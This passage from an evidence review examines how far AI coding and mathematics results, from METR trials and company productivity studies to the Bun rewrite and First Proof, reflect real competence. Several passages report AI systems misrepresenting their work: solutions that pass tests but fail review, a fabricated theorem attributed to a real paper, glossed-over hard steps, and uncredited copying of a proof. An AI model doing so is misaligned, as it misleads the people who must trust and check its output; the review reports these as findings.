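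One participant in the first trial had chosen tasks in much the same way, according to *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, so the 19 percent slowdown may be somewhat exaggerated too. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct the second trial's results for these choices. The correction raised the estimated speedup from 6 percent to about 20 percent, but the analysis deliberately used assumptions that favour a high figure.

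Programmers who used several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did other work while they waited. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or having each participant use AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would probably discourage even more of the programmers who rely on AI most from taking part.

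### Code that passes its tests

A programming contest accepts any program that passes the hidden tests. In March, METR (2026) reported how often maintainers of real projects would accept such programs. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents, without being told whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and the review focused on solutions that had passed its automatic tests.

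They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided every score by this human rate, so a model whose solutions were accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of these rejected solutions were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

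This is good evidence that a test score overstates how much finished work a company would get from an agent. METR itself says it is weaker evidence about what the agents could do, because they had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, which a human programmer would normally read before trying again. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure, so developers can evidently improve this part of the work too.

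### A company that doubled its output

By 2026 there were records from companies where AI wrote most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The company reached the target by April 2026.

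| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer was 2.09 times as high as before, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave smaller effects, one of which could have been due to chance.

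The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the result of METR's first trial, which took place entirely in old, complicated projects.

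It is harder to tell whether quality held up. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise. But people can undo a faulty change only after they notice the fault, and they were reading less of the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites less reassuring figures that the vendor Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than individual output.

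### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier. The table shows the percentage increase from each kind of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, an interactive agent edits files while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent works alone and submits a pull request.

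| What they counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 10 | 20 | Not estimated | 30 |

Without autonomous agents, AI raised commits by about 145 percent and releases by 30 percent, so the increase in commits was almost five times as large. The usually quoted increase in coding activity, up to 180 percent, slightly exaggerates the contrast because it includes autonomous agents and the figure for releases doesn't.

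Developers may also adopt a new tool just when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting rise of 23 percent in commits. Timing could therefore explain some of AI's apparent effect on commits, but not most of it.

The gains shrink at each step because people have to do something with the code before it becomes software. They review it, fit it together with other changes, and decide when it is ready to publish. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, if the output of one stage grows by a factor $A$ and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by

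$$G=\left[\theta A^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\theta$ is how much the next stage depends on what it receives, and $\sigma$ is how easily more of that material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are $\theta=0.75$ and $\sigma=0.25$, so $\rho=-3$. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many edited files, and the measured figure was 1.51. Even with infinite code, the number of edited files would grow by a factor of only $0.25^{-1/3}\approx 1.59$. Demirer and colleagues don't claim that software production follows this formula, but it explains how a tool can have a large effect on one task and a small one on the final product.

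At the company that doubled its pull requests, the bottleneck was review. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. Reviewers kept up mainly by approving more pull requests without comment. Elsewhere the effect of AI on review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The typical rate was eight percentage points lower for pull requests that did show traces, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

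Publishing more software doesn't guarantee more users either. Apple's App Store received about 100,000 new apps in April 2026, at least twice as many as in a typical month before 2025. But total use of each month's new apps didn't increase, and the share of them with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people don't have time for more.

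The two large studies reach different conclusions about why gains grow over time. He et al. found that output rose as developers used AI more, but couldn't separate this effect from the release of better models. Demirer et al. attribute most of the growth to the models. Output jumped among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, but not among early users of autocomplete, whose model hadn't changed. Their argument is reasonable, though autocomplete users may have had less to learn. Workplace gains are evidence of growing AI competence if they come from better models, but gains from practice would be better evidence of how well people had learned to supervise the AI.

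### Half a million lines in 11 days

The strongest single case for competence is a rewrite of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. *The Rustification of Bun* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year. Claude did it in 11 days under Sumner's supervision, at a cost of about $165,000.

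The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that 64 copies of Claude, working in parallel, rewrote all 535,496 lines in about two days. Each set of changes went through two AI reviews for faults before Claude saved it. The new program still didn't run after the rewrite, and Claude spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Sumner could then compare the new program with the old one using tests containing a million separate checks.

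Sumner says that Anthropic's Claude Code has used the new version since June, and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it uses the new version. But Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. He also had early access to Claude Fable 5, the model that did most of the work. We don't know how many similar attempts failed, because people rarely publish those.

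This project was much larger than any contest, and the result went into a product that people pay for. But it resembled a contest in other ways, because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and software could check almost all of it. Much of the work could also be split into small pieces, so under METR's rule for measuring task length, the project wouldn't count as a single year-long task.

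Supervision mattered as well. By his own account, quoted in Willison (2026), Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and having Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. He had written much of the original program and knew what a mistake would look like. The rewrite is therefore very good evidence that an expert with thorough tests can delegate a huge, well-defined project, but much weaker evidence that the same model could decide what a new product should do or notice on its own that the procedure needed changing.

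### AI research inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise the work that this measure counts as led by Claude. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led, so the figure could change if those models rated differently, even if the work stayed the same.

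OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks. If 70 percent of all such tasks succeeded, for example, agents would have completed fewer than 35 percent without help.

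A researcher may step in because it is quicker, even when the agent would eventually have succeeded. Still, the figure is low compared with METR's time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, and it fits Naam's argument that results on tidy tasks overstate what agents do in practice.

Both companies measured themselves, using their own definitions, and both sell the systems in question. The trend at one company may be informative if its definition stays the same, but Anthropic's 26 percent isn't comparable with any figure from OpenAI. The programmers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed, so even sincere impressions from staff wouldn't be conclusive.

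### Slow adoption and high output

Readers of these records can easily mistake slow adoption for proof that AI can't do the work, or a large amount of output for proof that it can. How well a study protects against either mistake depends on its design.

| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| METR's coin tosses | The effect of AI from the difficulty of the task | A small benefit and a large one on tasks people hold back |
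| METR's blind reviews | Code that passes tests from code that maintainers accept | Lack of ability and lack of feedback |
| One company, before and after | AI use from lasting differences between developers | Better models and more practice |
| Matched developers on GitHub | More code from more published software | Poor apps and busy users |
| The Bun rewrite | What is possible from what isn't | The work of the model, its supervisor and the tests |
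| The laboratories' own records | Growth over time, if the definition stays fixed | Ability, willingness to delegate and generous rating |

Releases could have risen by only 30 percent even if AI could do a programmer's job, because excellent code would still have been held up if nobody had time to review it. Adoption depends on budgets, habits, old code and the number of reviewers, and a better model changes none of these quickly. Even the company with unlimited AI tools needed ten months to reach its target.

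However, slow review partly reflects the quality of the AI's code, not just a shortage of reviewers. People review code because it might be wrong, and they need less time when they can trust it. Demirer and colleagues use a model of software production in which each hour of review can cover more AI output as the AI improves, until the output needs no review. Records of what reviewers found could show how much the code's quality slows review, unlike records of how much code a company merged.

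A company that has just set a target is probably more tempted by the opposite mistake, which is to treat more output as proportionally more productivity. Developers with all three kinds of AI tool wrote 17 times as many lines of code, but that doesn't mean they became 17 times as productive. Even merged pull requests are becoming a less reliable measure. A merge used to mean that a colleague had read the change and accepted it, which is close to the standard for job-level competence. If one AI tool writes the change, another reviews it, and a person approves it without comment, the merge is much weaker evidence that an attentive employer would have accepted the work.

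A company could check this cheaply by taking a random sample of merged changes, some written by people and some by AI, and asking experienced reviewers to judge them without knowing who wrote which, as METR did with models from 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the models that got full marks at the 2026 olympiad.

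## Solving stated problems and finding problems worth solving

In most of these workplaces, people decided what to build before an AI system wrote any code. Contestants have even less to decide, because contest problems are well posed. Each problem specifies exactly what the solver must produce and has an answer, and everyone agrees on how to tell whether an answer is right.

Before a contestant reads an olympiad problem, the setter has chosen it over many duller or hopeless ones, found a solution short enough to write in an hour or two, and agreed with the graders on what counts as complete. The contestant therefore knows that the problem is worth solving, and that if her proof is heading for thirty pages, there must be a shorter one. A researcher can spend months wondering whether a question is worth answering or whether a shorter proof exists.

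### What research needs besides proofs

Daniel Litt, who warned in 2025 against reading too much into short problems, also listed what he thought kept AI from doing good mathematical research on its own: trouble with long context, long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards, and a lack of training data (quoted by Willison). He thought many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing many jobs, though he allowed that some might already have gone. METR's results have since weakened the points about length. The point about rewards has held up better. Graders can mark a proof soon after someone writes it, but mathematicians may need years to find out whether a new definition was good.

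Kevin Buzzard's doubt came from his own career. He had an IMO gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate, but in a forum post quoted by Scientific American he recalled that he "was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". He later became a professor, so the medal did predict some of his later success, but he needed years of further study first.

This argument is incomplete when applied to AI, because much of what Buzzard lacked at that age was knowledge, and language models have read far more mathematics than any professor. According to Nature, Litt considers AI systems' knowledge of existing mathematics superhuman and their reasoning strong, and he is puzzled that they aren't already making big discoveries. A person with those advantages who never got tired or discouraged would presumably be making them. Either the systems lack some further ability,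 or people haven't yet learned to use the abilities the systems have.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which describes a series of tests on unpublished research questions, divides mathematical research into choosing the questions, developing the definitions and theories needed to approach them, and finding and proving the answers. Its example is the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about which three-dimensional shapes are really spheres. Grigori Perelman proved it, but first William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of dynamics to explain how they change. An olympiad tests only the last part, finding and proving answers, and *First Proof* acknowledges that its own tests do too.

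### Harder questions with known answers

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of several hundred unpublished problems, is somewhat closer to research than an olympiad is. The problems take specialists hours or days, and each answer is a number or formula that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10 percent in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By the middle of the year, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75 percent and Fable 5 88 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved.

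The later scores come from a corrected version of FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of all the benchmark's problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. But even if the old version had marked correct answers wrong on 42 percent of Tier 4 problems, a model that could solve every problem would have scored 58 percent, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

Abouzaid and colleagues note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's scores, but it can't explain Fable 5's, since Anthropic makes that model. The skill that wins olympiads, or something that developers improve along with it, evidently applies well beyond school mathematics. However, every FrontierMath problem of this kind is as well posed as a contest problem.

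### The first round of First Proof

In February 2026, the eleven organisers of First Proof published ten questions from research they were doing anyway. They had answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less and had never put the answers online. They then posted encrypted answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions.

Most of the questions were lemmas, which are intermediate steps in a larger proof. The organisers thought the larger results were beyond current AI systems, and they point out that identifying the lemmas a large result needs takes significant effort. That work was already done for anyone who attempted the questions. Even so, Litt said in Scientific American that a system able to resolve all ten would be very useful to a professional mathematician.

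Nobody formally graded the results. AI systems appear to have at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten problems, and Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. But according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), the organisers found some solutions almost impossible to check, and it could sometimes be hard to tell how much people had helped.

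The rules excluded mathematical help from people, but the organisers didn't enforce them. OpenAI said it had run its model with "limited human supervision" and had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes this statement and calls such help a breach of the rules. The help may have been small, but choosing which unfinished idea to retry is one of the judgements research requires. A result obtained this way therefore doesn't show that the model can make that judgement itself.

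### The second round

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors wrote down beforehand how novel their argument was and how long it had taken. In 30-minute trials, versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the ten.

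The organisers accepted only systems built on publicly available models and turned down offers to test companies' internal ones. Each system received the ten problems and had 24 hours to answer without further human contact. About 30 experts then refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it and wouldn't need to see the correction.

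The number of passes in this table follows from the published verdicts.

| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 1,014 |

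ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, and technical faults also damaged some of Momus's work. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT alone and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two that ChatGPT had failed, but its rejected answer to Problem 4 cost $951.

Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one of the four systems. People usually quote this figure, but it makes the systems look somewhat better than they are, because it counts the best answer to each problem after experts have marked them all. A mathematician who ran all four systems would have received 39 solutions, 22 of which didn't pass, and would have had to work out which ones were correct. Nature concluded that the systems fell short of top mathematicians.

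*Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August 2026 article, relates the June results to what it calls the "AI Capability Conjecture". The template version is that some AI tools will soon accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, at some cost, with some supervision and some rate of success. If even weak versions were false, mathematicians could carry on largely as before. The results make the weakest versions very hard to deny. They are much less informative about stronger versions, such as one in which the tools need no supervision or succeed nearly every time.

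### Which part of the work the systems did

The contributors' notes show how much work remained once each problem had been stated. Sucharit Sarkar and his coauthors had defined a new kind of geometric object and wanted to know whether it could always be shrunk to a point. Sarkar wrote that the novelty lay in the definition, and that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood it. The coauthors tried for two or three hours to prove that the object had a related property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four AI systems also found counterexamples, and this was the only problem that every system solved.

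Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four or five months of work into Problem 6 over several years. That work included a summer that produced only a special case, and a later attempt during which they realised they could prove something stronger. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given the finished statement and told to prove it, and it wrote an essentially flawless solution for $11. A fairer comparison would count only the time Greene and McCoy would have needed from the finished statement, but that isn't known.

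The systems that solved Problem 2 relied on an existing proof. Richard Schwartz had spent about four years, off and on, proving how long a strip of paper must be, relative to its width, to be twisted into a Möbius band (a loop with a half-twist). For First Proof he restated the question in a different mathematical setting, so that nobody could simply apply his theorem. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil followed parts of the paper line by line, down to its labels, without citing it.

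This is less damning in research than it would be in a contest. If a contestant adapts a solution she has seen, her score overstates her ability to invent one, but a researcher who finds the right earlier paper and adapts it is doing her job, as long as she gives credit. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly. Howlett also describes a system that used a strategy the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Wide reading and patience are advantages in research, though neither helps much with deciding what to investigate.

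The best evidence of originality comes from Problem 5, on whether a heat equation with random disturbances has at most one long-run statistical state. Its contributors had needed four or five weeks and a team with the right mix of expertise to solve it. ProofCouncil took a different approach and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

Problem 3 shows a limit of the same system. It asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and the contributors considered noticing a connection with a conjecture almost 40 years old their main achievement. ProofCouncil proved some new cases and passed, but neither it nor the other three systems found the connection. Of the ten problems, this one probably came closest to testing how well a system can frame a problem, because finding the connection meant recognizing the question as a different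 form of another one.

The failures would worry an employer more than the missing citations. On Problem 4, which no system solved, ChatGPT quoted a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. Referees repeatedly found solutions that covered routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest one, sometimes with a remark that it followed from standard arguments.

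### Problems that nobody had solved

Nobody can promise that an open problem has a short solution, or that the statement to be proved is true. AI systems have now solved some of these problems as well. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports one solution to a puzzle that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed eight decades earlier, with a $500 reward. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the solution "spectacular". *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, an interview published by the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures, discusses an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. The well-known conjecture is that if a system of polynomials meets a simple condition, other polynomials can undo it.

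These results are hard to reconcile with the view that contest skill doesn't carry over to other problems. But famous successes don't show how often the systems fail, and the quality of the solutions varies. Litt called one AI solution to an Erdős problem "reasonably interesting", but he hadn't found earlier ones interesting.

Tests on a fixed list of open problems count failures as well as successes. On Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent) within a fixed budget and reportedly five (7 percent) across all attempts. These scores are far below Astra's 97.6 percent on FrontierMath, but mathematicians had failed to solve any of the 68 problems, and some may be beyond anyone's reach. Solving even two is impressive, but a research mathematician who gives the model her own open problems should expect it to fail on most of them.

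*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) extends this approach by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures. The conjectures come from mathematicians, whereas in some other tests a language model generates questions from paper abstracts. Random sampling removes the bias toward successes, but people still make the conjectures.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 is harder to interpret. The company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Judging the model's research ability from these manuscripts would require knowing how many problems it tried, who chose them, and how many of the results other mathematicians wanted.

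A proof checked in Lean establishes a formal result under stated assumptions, as the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the formal statement matches the intended mathematics, whether the result is new or important, and how much people contributed.

### Research with no fixed standard of success

In most sciences, an investigator also has to decide which experiment would answer a question and when the evidence is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

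Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question themselves may be strict judges of another answer. But these cases resemble those of the programs that passed their tests and then failed a maintainer's review. The agents could do each technical step, but their work didn't satisfy the people who had wanted the question answered. The agents also had a question to start from, which a scientist beginning a new project often does not.

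Earlier experiments did ask a model to propose the research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write project ideas and to judge ideas without knowing their source. The judges rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the researchers'.

The Stanford group then had 43 researchers each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea (*The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 2025). When other experts reviewed the finished projects, the model's ideas lost much more of their original score than the human ideas did, and they no longer led. The model was from 2024, and a newer one might do better. Carrying out the ideas is still the right way to test them, because a proposal can sound original because it doesn't work and so nobody has tried it.

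### Unable, or rarely tested?

People have seldom asked AI systems to find good problems, and have seldom measured the results when they did, so the evidence doesn't establish the claim of some sceptics that AI systems can't do it. First Proof's organisers consider new conjectures and definitions at least as important as proofs, yet in June they wrote that they had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI systems can produce them. Referees can quickly agree that a proof has a gap, but they may disagree for years about whether a definition is useful, because that may depend on what other people do with it.

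The same difficulty affects training. A developer can reward a model for thousands of correct proofs in a day, but no program can determine which of two questions will matter in ten years. If models are worse at finding problems than at solving them, this is a likely reason, and it would not be evidence that the weakness is permanent.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports cases in which algorithms formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention. So AI systems can formulate problems in the sense of writing down a new statement and settling it, but that doesn't mean they choose statements that anyone else cares about.

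Greg Burnham's team at Epoch AI collects unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program could verify, and he says the bottleneck is thinking of problems. He doesn't think AI systems are very good at finding suitable ones, though he admits the requirements are somewhat unnatural. METR had similar trouble getting useful test designs from models, although the models have been improving.

Current practice doesn't settle the question either. In a project that Buzzard began in 2025 to translate recent theorems into Lean, people define the difficult mathematical objects and machines produce the proofs (Felix, 2025). OpenAI says that people still set the priorities for its automated research intern. People may divide the work this way because machines would be bad at defining the objects and setting the priorities, because they trust machines only with work that people can check, or because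 they enjoy choosing the question.

Mathematicians could directly test how well a model chooses problems, though the test would be slow. They could mix the model's conjectures with ones by doctoral students and established researchers, have specialists rate them without knowing the source, and then pay people to work on a random sample for a few months. The Stanford experiments did roughly this for one branch of computer science. Until someone does it in several fields with current models, an olympiad medal is almost no evidence for or against a system's ability to choose problems.

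### Stated problems at work

Proponents can reply that most employees don't choose their problems either. A programmer fixes reported bugs, an accountant prepares the return that the law requires, and a freelancer on Upwork follows a client's brief. If AI systems could solve any problem that someone states, they could do a large share of paid work without having an original idea. This reply is sound for such jobs, so an inability to find problems, even if proven, would mainly be a reason to doubt that AI systems could work as independent scientists, entrepreneurs and senior managers.

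But most problems at work are stated without being well posed. Suppose a manager asks an analyst why sales fell in the spring. The company's records may not contain the answer, and nobody has decided what would count as an adequate explanation. The analyst may find that sales only seemed to fall because a large order had slipped into the next quarter. She then has to say that the question was mistaken and suggest a better one.

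Some of First Proof's mathematics problems asked whether something was true without giving away the answer. On two of them, Problems 1 and 8, Momus settled on the wrong answer and tried to prove it. The other systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro got Problem 1 right, so a stronger model may avoid this mistake. The mathematicians had a known solution and two or three referees to catch such errors, whereas the manager has only the analyst's report.
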